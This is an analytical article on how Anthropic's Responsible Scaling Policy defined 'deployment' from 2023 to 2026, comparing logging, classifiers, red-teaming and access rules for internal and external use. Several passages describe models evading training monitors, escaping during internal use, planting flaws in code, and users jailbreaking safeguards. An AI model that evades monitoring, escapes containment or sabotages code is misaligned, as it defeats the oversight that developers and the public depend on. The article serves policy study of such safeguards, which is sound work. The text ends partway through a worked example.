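# How Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy Has Defined Deployment, 2023 to 2026

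## What the policy is and why the meaning of deployment matters

The Responsible Scaling Policy is the framework that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, uses to manage catastrophic risks from them. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023. It was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The design followed an outline by ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR.

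Version 1.0 of the policy defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model (Anthropic, 2023). It gives thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of that scale. Other company rules cover misinformation, bias and ordinary abuse of the products.

The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic can rewrite it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board of directors then approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect members of the board. Board approval was already required when Anthropic announced the policy in 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). The company must also publish each new version by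 the day it takes effect and log what changed, so outsiders can follow the meaning of a single word from one version to the next.

### Abilities and safeguards

The policy's basic rule is that certain abilities call for certain safeguards. Anthropic took the idea from American biosafety levels, under which laboratories handle more dangerous pathogens with stricter precautions, and called its own levels AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In 2023, a chess program was at ASL-1. That year's Claude was at ASL-2 because it could give some information about biological weapons, but too unreliably to be of practical use. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or that show a low level of autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above to be defined later. At first, "ASL" described both models and safeguards, but since October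 2024 it has referred only to safeguards.

Since October 2024, Anthropic has called the ability that triggers the rule a Capability Threshold. One example is the weapons threshold, CBRN-3 (the letters stand for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such weapons. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model at that threshold needs ASL-3 safeguards. If Anthropic cannot show that a model falls well short of a threshold, it must act as though the model had reached it. If the stronger safeguards are not ready, it must find an interim substitute or hold back.

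Anthropic loosened this arrangement in 2026. The current policy separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Earlier versions listed required controls, but for future models the current policy mostly describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make. It still pairs abilities with matching protections.

### Theft and use

A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines without filters or monitoring, and can train it further until it stops refusing dangerous requests. Customers don't receive the weights. They send requests to computers controlled by Anthropic or a partner, which run the model and return its answers. At each step, the operator can filter the text, keep a record or close the account.

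Protecting a model from theft and protecting the world from its use require different safeguards. Preventing theft means guarding the weights by giving few people access, encrypting them, setting up alarms, and checking the software that touches them. Preventing harmful use means controlling what people can get out of the model by training it to refuse, limiting who may use it, and running classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan requests and answers for signs of harm. Neither set of safeguards replaces the other, because a customer could still talk a model with well-guarded weights into explaining how to make a nerve agent, and a thief could run a stolen copy without the classifiers.

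Anthropic has kept these jobs apart since 2023, though the labels have changed. Version 1.0 had "Containment Measures" for training and storing a model and "Deployment Measures" for using it. Since version 2.0 the names have been "Security Standard" and "Deployment Standard". The division is imperfect. A model might also cause harm by pursuing goals that nobody meant it to have, which AI researchers call misalignment, even if nobody steals or misuses it. In 2023 Anthropic listed a model escaping on its own during internal use as a containment risk, alongside theft, even though the model would be in use at the time.

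### The versions

Anthropic's changelog gives these effective dates:

- **Version 1.0, 19 September 2023:** the original policy.
- **Version 2.0, 15 October 2024:** a rewrite built around Capability Thresholds and the safeguards each one requires.
- **Version 2.1, 31 March 2025:** a new weapons threshold concerning state programs, and two separate thresholds for automated AI research.
- **Version 2.2, 14 May 2025:** a narrower range of insiders against whom the ASL-3 Security Standard must protect.
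- **Version 3.0, 24 February 2026:** a second full rewrite, which introduced Risk Reports, periodic public assessments of the risks of Anthropic's models.
- **Version 3.1, 2 April 2026:** a clearer threshold for automated research, and a statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not oblige it to.
- **Version 3.2, 29 April 2026:** new powers for the Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside review of Risk Reports.
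- **Version 3.3, 26 May 2026:** a revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and changed rules for updates on individual models.
- **Version 3.4, 8 July 2026:** a further revision of the automated-research threshold, and new rules on the coverage and redaction of Risk Reports.

### What hangs on the word

In software, deploying a program usually means putting it into service, but the word doesn't specify who will use it. Suppose a company promises to have classifiers that screen for weapons questions in place before it deploys a model. If "deploy" means selling access to the public, the company can let its own staff use the same model for months with no classifiers and still keep its promise.

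If deployment meant every running of a model, and the full safeguards had to be in place first, the tests that determine whether the model needs them could not take place. To find out whether a model can help with a weapon, testers have to ask a version that does not refuse. Anthropic made this a requirement in version 2.2 of the policy, under which testers must work on models without the safety training that could hide an ability. A workable definition therefore has to allow some use without the full safeguards, and the difficulty is deciding which.

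When it launched the policy, Anthropic compared it to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before a product reaches the market. The comparison suits cars better than AI models, because a prototype car mostly stays in a garage or on a test track, while an unreleased model may already be writing the company's code and helping to produce its successor. A good part of the model's effect on the world can therefore come before any market release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, similarly claims that catastrophic harm from forms of misalignment that the company already knows about, or that appear only in particular contexts, is less likely to come from use outside the company than from use inside it.

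Misuse safeguards have had such gaps in practice. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. From then until April 2026, its contractors held 133 million chats with those classifiers off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which drew on the August Risk Report. That number does not show whether any of them produced anything dangerous. Whether the chats breached the policy depends first on whether a contractor's chat counted as deployment under the version then in force.

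By late 2026 Anthropic was treating release and internal use as separate decisions. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a 30 November essay by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, because its classifiers against misuse were not yet good enough. It had also delayed what he called the "full internal deployment" of a frontier model because it wanted more testing and stronger monitoring and controls before its own staff used the model freely. A single yes-or-no definition of deployment cannot describe a model that is ready for one of these steps but not the other.

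### Eight uses of a model

"Inside" and "outside" are still too coarse, because a model does several kinds of work in each place and the risks differ. Eight uses matter for the policy:

1. **Storing the weights.**
2. **Training**, including training in which the model produces outputs.
3. **Safety testing.**
4. **Ordinary work by employees.**
5. **Large-scale autonomous research** inside the company.
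6. **Access for vetted outsiders** with reduced safeguards.
7. **Service through a partner's cloud.**
8. **General access** for the public and ordinary customers.

Suppose Anthropic is training a model that will turn out to be able to help a chemistry student make a nerve agent. Long before training ends, the company saves partly trained copies of the model's weights. Nobody is using a stored copy to answer questions, so the danger at this point is theft, which remains possible for as long as a copy exists.

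Early in training, a model learns to predict text, and nobody reads its predictions. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. At this stage the model writes answers, runs code and operates tools thousands of times without a request from any user. Whether this counts as "use" matters when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in which the company stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning on pre-release models and built a classifier to monitor it. The classifier had to be designed so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

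Testers then deliberately ask our imaginary model for the nerve agent. They are the people most likely to see its worst outputs, and they work with its refusals removed. Not all of them are employees. Johnson reported that Anthropic has placed outside evaluators, including METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, within the company with "employee-like access" to its models. This makes it harder to sort people into insiders and outsiders.

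If the test results are acceptable, or sometimes while the tests are still running, employees begin to use the model for their work. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said its staff used that model more than any other, and used it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out a task of many steps by itself. A malicious employee could misuse this access, and so could a misaligned model, for instance by planting a flaw in code that nobody reads closely.

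In autonomous research, many copies of a model pursue a research goal together, choosing and running experiments with no person directing each step. There may be no human user, so safeguards that watch for a user's bad intentions are of little use. The risk depends instead on how much the copies can change and whether anyone would notice. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, running an unreleased model for "large-scale, fully autonomous research" is enough for the next Risk Report to cover that model.

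The first outsiders to use the model for their own purposes might be a laboratory developing treatments for nerve-agent poisoning. Standard classifiers would block much of its legitimate work, so the company might relax them for that laboratory alone. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) includes a plan from October 2024 for such cases. The company would vet partners for their trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended work. This vetting would make up for the weaker filters, so the arrangement depends on choosing the right partners.

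Next, a cloud company offers the model to its own customers. Anthropic's technical documentation page *Model deprecations* distinguishes platforms that Anthropic operates from those that partners operate, such as Amazon Bedrock and one of the services on Google Cloud. The partners set their own dates for retiring a model. When a partner runs the service, it is no longer obvious who filters requests, keeps records and can shut off a customer.

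General access comes last, when anyone can open an account on Claude.ai or pay to connect their own software to the model through a programming interface (API). Anthropic knows little about most of these people, and with so many users, a few will try hard to get around the safeguards. General access is deployment under every version of the policy.

Few models follow the list in order. Storage continues throughout, and a model may reach a partner's cloud on the day it reaches the public. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed that August as Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it does not intend to release and that Model 2 was one of them. By then, Anthropic's staff were using Model 2 heavily for coding and agentic work and had found it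 noticeably better at many internal tasks.

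## Version 1.0 (September 2023): producing outputs, inside or outside the company

Anthropic did not formally define "deployment" in Version 1.0 and used the word in two ways. In the rules for dangerous models, it covered any use in which the model produced outputs, whether for employees or customers. In the passages about schedules and existing customers, it meant releasing a product.

### Use and possession

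METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), the outline behind the policy, already treated using a model and building a stronger one as separate decisions. Under this outline, a developer states which abilities it can handle with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying its models, scaling them up, or both.

Anthropic similarly divided the risks into deployment risks, which came from active use of a model, and containment risks, which came from merely possessing it. Deployment risks included harm by people using the API or another public interface, as well as misuse by malicious or compromised insiders. A dishonest employee could therefore pose a containment risk by copying the weights or a deployment risk by asking the model for help with a weapon.

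A summary table in the policy listed the safeguards for each level in two columns. Containment Measures were "Required to store model weights", and Deployment Measures were "Required for internal/external use". In the more exact rules for ASL-3, Anthropic promised additional measures for "producing ASL-3 model outputs (externally or internally)", as opposed to only training or possessing such a model.

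Version 1.0's wording counted safety tests, employees' everyday work with the model, autonomous research, and every kind of access for outsiders as deployment, regardless of who was asking or whether anyone was paying. Reinforcement learning also counted, because it runs on the model's own outputs. The early, text-predicting stage of training did not count, nor did storing the weights.

The wording also covered more than selling access. Anthropic listed the release of a model's weights, after which nobody can withdraw the model, as a form of deployment that might need testing. It warned that an ASL-3 model released this way might never pass the tests.

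### The ASL-3 Deployment Measures

These seven measures came on top of everything ASL-2 required. The most demanding was red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results out of a model. A model passed only if world-class specialists, working with people skilled at prompting, failed to extract information that would significantly enable a catastrophe. The tests had to cover at least cybersecurity and extreme chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic expected them to take "many dozens of hours" per topic, and said they might include experiments comparing people who had the model with similar people who did not.

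Whether a model belonged at ASL-3 was a separate question. To answer it, Anthropic looked at the model's underlying knowledge and abilities, because a thief could probably remove its safety training for less than 1% of the original training cost. The red-teamers tested the model as a user would encounter it, with its safety training and misuse detection active. A model could therefore be dangerous enough to need ASL-3 safeguards and still pass the red-teaming if those safeguards worked.

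The second measure extended the tests to every form in which Anthropic offered the model. If customers could fine-tune it, meaning train it further on their own data, the red-teamers had to try fine-tuning it too.

The third measure was automated detection of attempts at catastrophic misuse, using classifiers or similar technology. Inputs and outputs were to be kept for at least 30 days to help in an emergency. Customers could hold these records themselves where appropriate, for instance in their own cloud accounts, and Anthropic said it would look into exceptions for some low-risk uses. In the most serious cases, Anthropic would work with law enforcement or national security authorities.

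Anthropic would also share red-teaming results and information about certain threats with other AI developers, within legal and security limits. It would promptly fix any newly discovered weakness that enabled catastrophic harm, such as a jailbreak (a way to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). It suggested making the fix within half the time in which the harm could realistically occur, so if attackers needed ten days to exploit a jailbreak, the company would have five to close it.

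Tiered access, the sixth measure, allowed a small group of vetted users to use a model with dangerous abilities if their legitimate work required those abilities. Anthropic gave the example of biology abilities that might help cancer researchers. Users' organizations would have to commit to strong security and internal controls, and there had to be enough oversight. Anthropic did not explain how this fitted with the red-teaming rule. The researchers would need some of the same information that red-teamers had to fail to get from the model, so tiered access only makes sense as an exception to that rule. The policy did not exempt these users from detection or record-keeping.

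### Internal usage controls

The remaining measure, which had two parts, applied the output test inside the company. First, the automated detection that Anthropic planned for customers would also cover internal use at Anthropic and at its distribution partners, the companies that offer Claude through their own services. An engineer at a cloud company trying out an ASL-3 model at work would therefore face the same screening as a paying customer.

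Second, Anthropic would log every output from internal use, along with the input that led to it, and keep both for at least 30 days. Its examples of internal use were red-teaming, reinforcement learning, and other research and development. The rule applied even to outputs "used for training". Without that phrase, the company could have classed millions of outputs as part of the training process and kept no record of them.

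Anthropic wrote that customers' data "should be retained", with room for low-risk exceptions. It listed no exceptions for internal use, so record-keeping was stricter, at least on paper, for Anthropic's own researchers than for the public. One likely reason is privacy, which the company mentioned when discussing customers' data. Another is that people inside the company do things with a model that customers can't, such as running it without its refusals.

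Anthropic also said it would monitor the logs for abnormal activity, including harmful use and "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions". Harmful use here means misuse by an employee. The unexpected attempts would come from the model itself, which might, for example, try to reach an outside server during a training exercise.

Anthropic promised to take alarms seriously and respond promptly, but it set no deadline and named nobody to do the monitoring. It did not require anyone to stop the model while an alarm was under investigation. The 30-day minimum was also short for research in which a flaw may come to light months later.

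A reader also spotted a puzzle in the wording almost at once. In the discussion of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, the 2023 launch announcement, on the online forum LessWrong, the reader quoted the clause on producing outputs "externally or internally" and asked how anyone could red-team an ASL-3 model before it had produced ASL-3 outputs. The discussion shows no direct reply.

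Taken literally, the rule required a model to pass red-teaming before red-teaming could begin. But the internal usage controls listed red-teaming as a kind of internal use to be logged, so Anthropic presumably meant detection and logging to start with the first output, and wider use to wait until the model had passed red-teaming. That order is sensible, but Anthropic did not write it down. It also did not say whether employees could use a model for ordinary work after logging had started but before red-teaming had finished.

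### A model that reaches ASL-3 in mid-training

Version 1.0 would have required Anthropic to test a successor to Claude 2 for ASL-3 abilities whenever the model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of computing needed to get the same result without any improvement in training methods, so better methods count as extra computing. The policy also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools.

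Anthropic designed the tests to give early warning. It aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between the point where a test would trigger and the level that worried it. A model that narrowly avoided the trigger would therefore be at about one-sixth of that level. By the next test, after a fourfold increase in effective compute, it would be at about two-thirds, and the test should catch it before it got there. This assumes that Anthropic achieved the sixfold margin.

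Now suppose a test triggers. If the ASL-3 Containment Measures are ready, Anthropic makes sure they are active and training continues. If they aren't, training stops while the company analyzes the risk, and one of three things happens:

- **The alarm was false.** Anthropic writes better tests, updates the policy and resumes training.
- **The model is close to ASL-3.** Training stays paused until the company has defined the next level and put its Containment Measures in place.
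- **The model is already past the threshold.** Anthropic locks down access to the weights at once. Senior people, including the chief executive and the head of information security, decide whether the danger is great enough to delete them.

To resume training in our example, the company mainly needs better security. Criminals, terrorists and other attackers without a state's resources must be unlikely to succeed in stealing the weights, and a state must be unable to steal them without significant expense. Only staff who need to know may see the training techniques and detailed settings. Anthropic must also have defined ASL-4 and worked out how to test for its warning signs.

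Commenters in the *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* discussion disagreed about how firm the security commitments were. One called them merely aspirational, with no timeline. Another answered that the timeline was fairly strong, because the measures had to be ready before Anthropic scaled to ASL-3 models. A further comment pointed out that the appendix listing the measures used the words "labs should" rather than "we will". The main text was firmer and made the Containment Measures a condition for training.

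While the model is only learning to predict text, Anthropic can continue training it without safeguards on use, such as a classifier, as long as the weights are well guarded.

By the time reinforcement learning begins and the model starts attempting tasks, the company must have detection running and must log and monitor everything the model writes. The same controls apply when employees try the model.

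Customers were the last to get access. Before they did, red-teamers had to test the model in every form in which it would be offered and fail to extract anything that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Anthropic also needed a way to detect misuse by individual users and a process for fixing jailbreaks quickly. If a cloud company was going to sell access, its contract had to bind it to the same or similar safety measures. At ASL-3, Anthropic also had to be able to restrict access to a released model in an extreme emergency.

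To discover that a model is at ASL-3, testers must fine-tune a partly trained copy and make it answer dangerous questions, and it is unclear whether those answers count as ASL-3 outputs. *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP* criticized the policy for not making clear which level applied to a model before testing. Treating an untested model as ASL-2 was more convenient, but ASL-3 was the more secure choice because a test might reveal the danger too late to protect the model. Even the pause could alert thieves that the model was worth stealing.

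A commenter replied that the policy clearly treated a model as ASL-2 until it triggered a test with a built-in safety margin, after which the ASL-3 measures applied. Vaniver did not think a margin solved the problem, since every stronger model would still cross the line at some point, and it would be safer to cross it in a laboratory that already had ASL-3 security. The commenter seems right about what the policy says, but this means the answers that first revealed a dangerous ability could come from a model not yet covered by the ASL-3 logging rule. That model would still be somewhat short of the real danger only if the margin worked.

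### Deployment in the sense of release

Another clause in the same document treated deployment as involving only customers. It covered a deployed model that turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown. Anthropic would "halt further deployment to new customers" and check existing uses for serious risks. If it found an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. The clause made no provision for employees who were already using the model.

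Anthropic used the word in the same way in its financial commitment. It promised to manage its money so that it could afford a pause in training, or "an extended delay between training and deployment". If deployment began with the first internal output, a model that went through reinforcement learning would be deployed during training and there could hardly be such a delay, so the commitment makes sense only if deployment means release. Anthropic also listed "restricting internal model access" and safety reviews of new deployments as separate procedures to document and test.

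People discussing the launch used this meaning too. One reader of *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* asked what would happen if a model were found to be riskier months after its release, when businesses depended on it. A commenter who referred to Anthropic as "we" replied that the company would try very hard to avoid this, partly because "de-deployment would suck", and quoted the clause about new customers. The commenter added that Anthropic had chosen cautious thresholds and would test again every three months. Neither person mentioned what Anthropic's own staff would do with the model in the meantime.

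Once Anthropic had reclassified the released model as ASL-3, the internal usage controls would have applied to its staff under the other set of rules. But the policy required the company to suspend only new customers' access, not internal use, while it put controls in place, so employees could have kept using the model as before without violating the emergency clause.

The following year, Anthropic described the policy in a way that made it even less clear whether internal use was covered. In *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the company acknowledged that the original was ambiguous in some cases. It promised that models with certain dangerous abilities would be "trained, stored and deployed" only under the ASL-3 standard. An employee who asks a finished model for help with code is neither training nor storing it, so the promise would cover this use only if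 "deployed" included use inside the company. The summary did not indicate that it did.

### Escape during internal use

The risk of a model escaping during internal use did not fit the division between use and possession. Anthropic classed it as a containment risk, although the model would have to be running to escape. Logs that might reveal an attempt were part of the Deployment Measures, under internal usage controls, while barriers that might stop it, such as keeping weights in restricted storage and letting people reach them only through managed interfaces, were part of the Containment Measures. The security appendix also included some controls on use, such as blocking malicious queries and limiting how much a person could run the model with one set of credentials.

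At ASL-3 the overlap mattered less than it might seem, because Anthropic judged that a model at that level would be unlikely to overcome even simple security measures or to survive for long outside the company. There was still a small risk that a stolen copy might learn to survive and spread after somebody improved it. The ASL-3 Containment Measures were therefore mostly meant to prevent theft. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares the safety commitments of AI companies, made the same qualification in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024), writing that the old idea of containment was supposed to cover a model copying itself out of the company, but "not really at ASL-3."

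For ASL-4, Anthropic offered only an early guess, in which the main defense against escape was to monitor the model during use. Automated systems would check all use, internal and external, for attempts to cause harm, steal weights or alter training runs. Alarms would trigger a shutdown procedure, and red-teamers would have to confirm that a model could not do harm faster than the system could catch it. Anthropic would also need an "affirmative case" that its models would not try to undermine its safety measures or cause a catastrophe on their own.

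### What the rules left outside

Version 1.0 did not require Deployment Measures at any safety level for possessing a model or for training it without sampling outputs. These gaps were deliberate, and the Containment Measures covered them. Requiring a finished system of classifiers before training could begin would have delayed work without preventing any misuse.

Internal use at ASL-2 is a different matter. The summary table required Deployment Measures for "internal/external use" at this level too, but Anthropic had plainly written the measures themselves for products:

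- It would publish model cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, limits and intended uses.
- It would enforce an acceptable use policy, with the option of cutting off access after extreme misuse.
- Users of its consumer and API products would have a way to report harmful outputs.
- It would train models to refuse harmful requests.
- Classifiers would look for harmful prompts and answers on Claude.ai, on Anthropic's own API and at its distribution partners.
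- If customers could fine-tune a model automatically, Anthropic would filter their data and check that the model's safety training had survived.

Only the refusals would also apply to internal use, since they are part of the model, and even those are missing from the versions that testers use. The classifiers applied to three channels, all for customers. The list did not include internal tools, and no rule at ASL-2 required Anthropic to log what employees asked a model through them. The company did promise to limit access to the weights and to run a program against insider threats, but those were safeguards against theft.

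A footnote allowed Anthropic to switch off even the customer-facing detection tools in "a very limited number of use cases". Anthropic would decide case by case, and only for extremely low-risk uses that actively involved its own personnel. The footnote reads more naturally as a rule for special projects with customers, with Anthropic's staff present to monitor them, than as a rule for internal use. If the tools were meant to cover internal use, many kinds of research would have needed the exception, including tests in which people deliberately ask for dangerous information, and it is hard to call those tests extremely low-risk.

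Version 1.0 required little for ASL-2 models because Anthropic defined them as not yet posing a risk of catastrophe. By that definition, a missing log would not have led to a catastrophe. The ASL-2 measures were mostly things the company was already doing, and they overlapped with promises that it and other companies had made to the White House that July. In the launch announcement, Anthropic had assured customers that their current use of Claude would not change.

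The safety of this gap therefore depended on classifying models correctly. Vaniver argued that testing can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and wanted more monitoring of ASL-2 models after deployment to check that they still belonged at that level. Internal logs could have provided some of this evidence, often early, because employees tend to use a model before customers do.

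### Whether any model reached ASL-3

No model reached ASL-3 while version 1.0 was in force. Anthropic classed Claude 2 as ASL-2 in the policy. In October 2024, version 2.0 replaced the output test with separate standards for use and security, and Anthropic stated that all its models at that time had to meet the ASL-2 standards.

The closest examination in between was of Claude 3, in 2024. Anthropic's testers used "yellow lines", test scores set below the danger level so that a model would cross them first. According to the evaluation report, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the testers did not believe the model had crossed any of these lines, but they expected that they had substantially underestimated its capabilities. Their methods for removing its refusals were not the best available, and better prompting and fine-tuning might have revealed more capabilities.

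According to a passage a reader quoted in the discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, the teams guessed how likely the model was to cross the yellow lines after three more months of work on drawing out its abilities, with no further pretraining. They put the chance at roughly 30% for the autonomy line, 30% for at least one of the weapons lines, and 5% for the cyberattack lines. A contributor to the estimates warned against reading too much into them, partly because the next round of tests was still undecided. The yellow lines were also well short of ASL-3, and a member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team later wrote that the model had been far enough from the real thresholds for the risk of a mistake to be low.

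Stein-Perlman claimed that Anthropic had taken a test result that version 1.0 treated as the ASL-3 threshold for autonomy and relabeled it as only a yellow line, which would have complicated this record if true. The policy's wording was confusing because it set the threshold at success on half of a list of tasks, then described the five tasks on the list as placeholders. After others went through the text with him, he withdrew the charge and apologized. Even while making it, he had said that Claude 3 did not cross the threshold.

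The ASL-3 Deployment Measures in version 1.0, including the 30-day logs of internal use, never became binding for any model. Anthropic had already rewritten the rules when it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, to Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

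## Version 2.0 (October 2024): employees count as users, with different safeguards

Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024 and tied its strictest safeguards on use to the people using a model, rather than to the model's outputs as before. It defined Deployment Standards as the measures that keep its models safe for use by both external users (customers and other outsiders) and internal users ("i.e., our employees"). The measures had to allow beneficial use while reducing the risk of catastrophic misuse.

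An engineer who asked an unreleased model for help with code was therefore a user, and the standards applied to her. Version 1.0 would have covered her too, because the model was producing outputs. The two definitions give different results when nobody is asking the model for anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model may write many answers that only an automatic grader reads. Those answers are plainly outputs, but it is hard to say who the user is. Anthropic did not call the employee who started the training run a user, though one could.

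The definition is also unclear about people who work for Anthropic without being employees. An outside safety tester is probably an external user, but a contractor who works on the company's systems every day could count as either internal or external.

### A glossary without "deployment"

The new definition made clear whose use the standards cover, but not when a model counts as deployed. Anthropic added a glossary to version 2.0 with twelve entries, none of them for deployment.

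Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic often used "deployment" to mean release. The Security Standards were meant to protect a model throughout its life, "from development to deployment", as if deployment were the last stage. If a released model turned out to need ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking some answers or switching to a weaker model for one subject. Among measures that were safe enough, it would choose those that "minimize changes to customer experience". If no interim measure was good enough, it would "de-deploy" the model and replace it with a less capable one.

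It is unclear whether employees would also have to stop using a de-deployed model. They would if deployment includes internal use, but the passage is about keeping a service running for customers. In another footnote, Anthropic contrasted deploying a model "publicly" with "limited deployments", so at least some use short of a public release counted as deployment, but the footnote does not mention employees.

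Under the policy, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and would try to clarify the wording in the next update. In version 2.1, released in March 2025, Anthropic repeated the definition of Deployment Standards word for word.

### The seven criteria

To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts to misuse the dangerous ability. It set seven criteria for this. Four of them describe the deployed system in general and do not single out any group of users:

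- **Threat modeling.** Anthropic must make a compelling case that it has mapped the ways in which someone could use the system to cause a catastrophe, and must revise the map over time.
- **Defense in depth.** It must build several layers of protection, so that a later layer can catch what an earlier one misses.
- **Rapid remediation.** It must show that it will find and fix jailbreaks and other weaknesses before they meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to do catastrophic harm.
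- **Monitoring.** It must decide in advance what evidence would show that the risk is still acceptable, and review the system regularly against that evidence.

These four apply to internal use if the "deployed system" includes the tools employees use to access the model, as the definition of Deployment Standards suggests it does. The examples are more about customers, though. For instance, one way to monitor the system is to study responses to jailbreak bounties, which reward people for finding ways around the safeguards.

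The red-teaming criterion did not cover internal use. It required Anthropic to show that attackers with realistic access and resources would be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" seriously dangerous information from any "generally accessible systems". That phrase excludes tools that only employees can open and special versions for a few outside researchers.

Anthropic also left the red-teaming more open than before. According to a footnote, the criterion does not fix the number of hours, the level of access or the pass mark, because a sensible pass mark depends on other things, such as how well the company monitors use and how fast it can respond to jailbreaks. Testers were to look for information that "greatly increases" an attacker's ability compared with "other available tools". Anthropic did not specify in the criterion whether those tools included other companies' AI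 models. For the weapons threshold it did fix a baseline, the online resources of 2023, and the accompanying footnote describes using this baseline as a general aim of the policy. If the same baseline applied to red-teaming, Anthropic could not excuse a dangerous answer from Claude on the grounds that a rival's model would give it too.

The sixth criterion covered trusted users. Anthropic could share a version of a model with reduced safeguards if it first set criteria for when this was appropriate and showed that other controls would give "equivalent levels of assurance". The policy suggested combining vetting, secure access, monitoring, logging and incident response plans. For example, if the company removed a classifier that would have blocked most dangerous answers, the other controls had to make it about as confident that nobody would misuse those answers.

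This rule grew out of tiered access in version 1.0, which let Anthropic give vetted users a dangerous model only if their legitimate work could not be separated from the dangerous abilities. The new criterion dropped that condition and let Anthropic write its own. But it also required equivalent assurance, whereas version 1.0 had required only safe access with "sufficient oversight".

The last criterion concerns third-party environments, such as a cloud company's platform. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the other six criteria there, even if the partner had different safeguards. Version 1.0 had applied the internal usage controls to a partner's staff as well as Anthropic's employees. In version 2.0, the partner's staff seem to be external users in a third-party environment, and so no longer under the same rule as Anthropic's employees.

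### What the changelog adds

None of the seven criteria mentions employees, internal use or safety testing, but the changelog at the end of the document mentions all three. Anthropic explained there that general access systems still had to pass intensive red-teaming. For "internal use, safety testing and deployments to sufficiently trusted users", it would instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring.

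The entry explains how red-teaming can begin, which was unclear in version 1.0. Testers may now work with the model under access controls and monitoring, but the model must pass red-teaming before general access.

The policy is less clear about employees' ordinary work, because the changelog and the criteria do not quite match. Employees may count as trusted users, a reading supported by the heading of the changelog entry, which refers only to trusted users. In that case, Anthropic had to show that its internal controls gave as much assurance as the full set of safeguards for the public. Or internal use may be a separate category, as the list of three suggests. In that case, Anthropic needed access controls and monitoring, but no criterion stated how good they had to be.

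The first reading fits the document better. Anthropic described the changelog entry as a change to the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, and the trusted-users criterion is the only part of that standard that lets other controls replace the usual safeguards. But the only sentence that sets out what the company must do about its own staff is in the changelog, which is an odd place for it.

### The plans for access tiers

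On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic also published a "non-binding" description of the ASL-3 safeguards it was building. It planned four layers:

1. **Access controls** would adjust the safeguards to the setting and the expected users.
2. **Real-time classifiers** would scan requests and answers. They would update their score while the model was still writing, so the user would not have to wait for a check of the finished answer.
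3. **Slower monitoring** would examine the answers in more detail. A small model such as Claude 3 Haiku might scan everything cheaply and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
4. **Jailbreak detection** would look for attempts that had got past the other layers. Anthropic would then retrain the classifiers, and if it could not fix the weakness at once, it could change the model's instructions in the meantime.

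Claude.ai and the API would get the standard safeguards. Vetting outside partners, which would make up for weaker filters, was part of the first layer. Anthropic gave safety testing as an example of work that might need adjusted safeguards, but did not say which tier its employees would be in when they used a model to write code or analyze data.

The plans covered employees in more detail in the section on security. Anthropic intended to give staff different levels of clearance, to let researchers work through tools that did not expose the weights, and to grant access to the weights only temporarily and after a colleague approved it. These controls make it harder for an employee to steal a model but do much less to stop that employee from asking it for help with a weapon.

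Version 2.0 set no threshold for cyberattack abilities, but Anthropic promised to keep assessing them and to consider tiered access or a gradual release for models that were very good at such attacks. The tests could take place before or after deployment.

### One model, three users

Suppose an Anthropic model can help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and that the model has met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. Three people each ask it which mutations would let a dangerous virus escape a vaccine.

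The first is a customer who opened an account last week. The model should refuse, and if it doesn't, a classifier should block the answer. Before release, red-teamers tried to get this kind of information from the public system, and Anthropic concluded that customers like this one were highly unlikely to get it consistently. If the customer invents a new jailbreak, Anthropic must find and fix it quickly.

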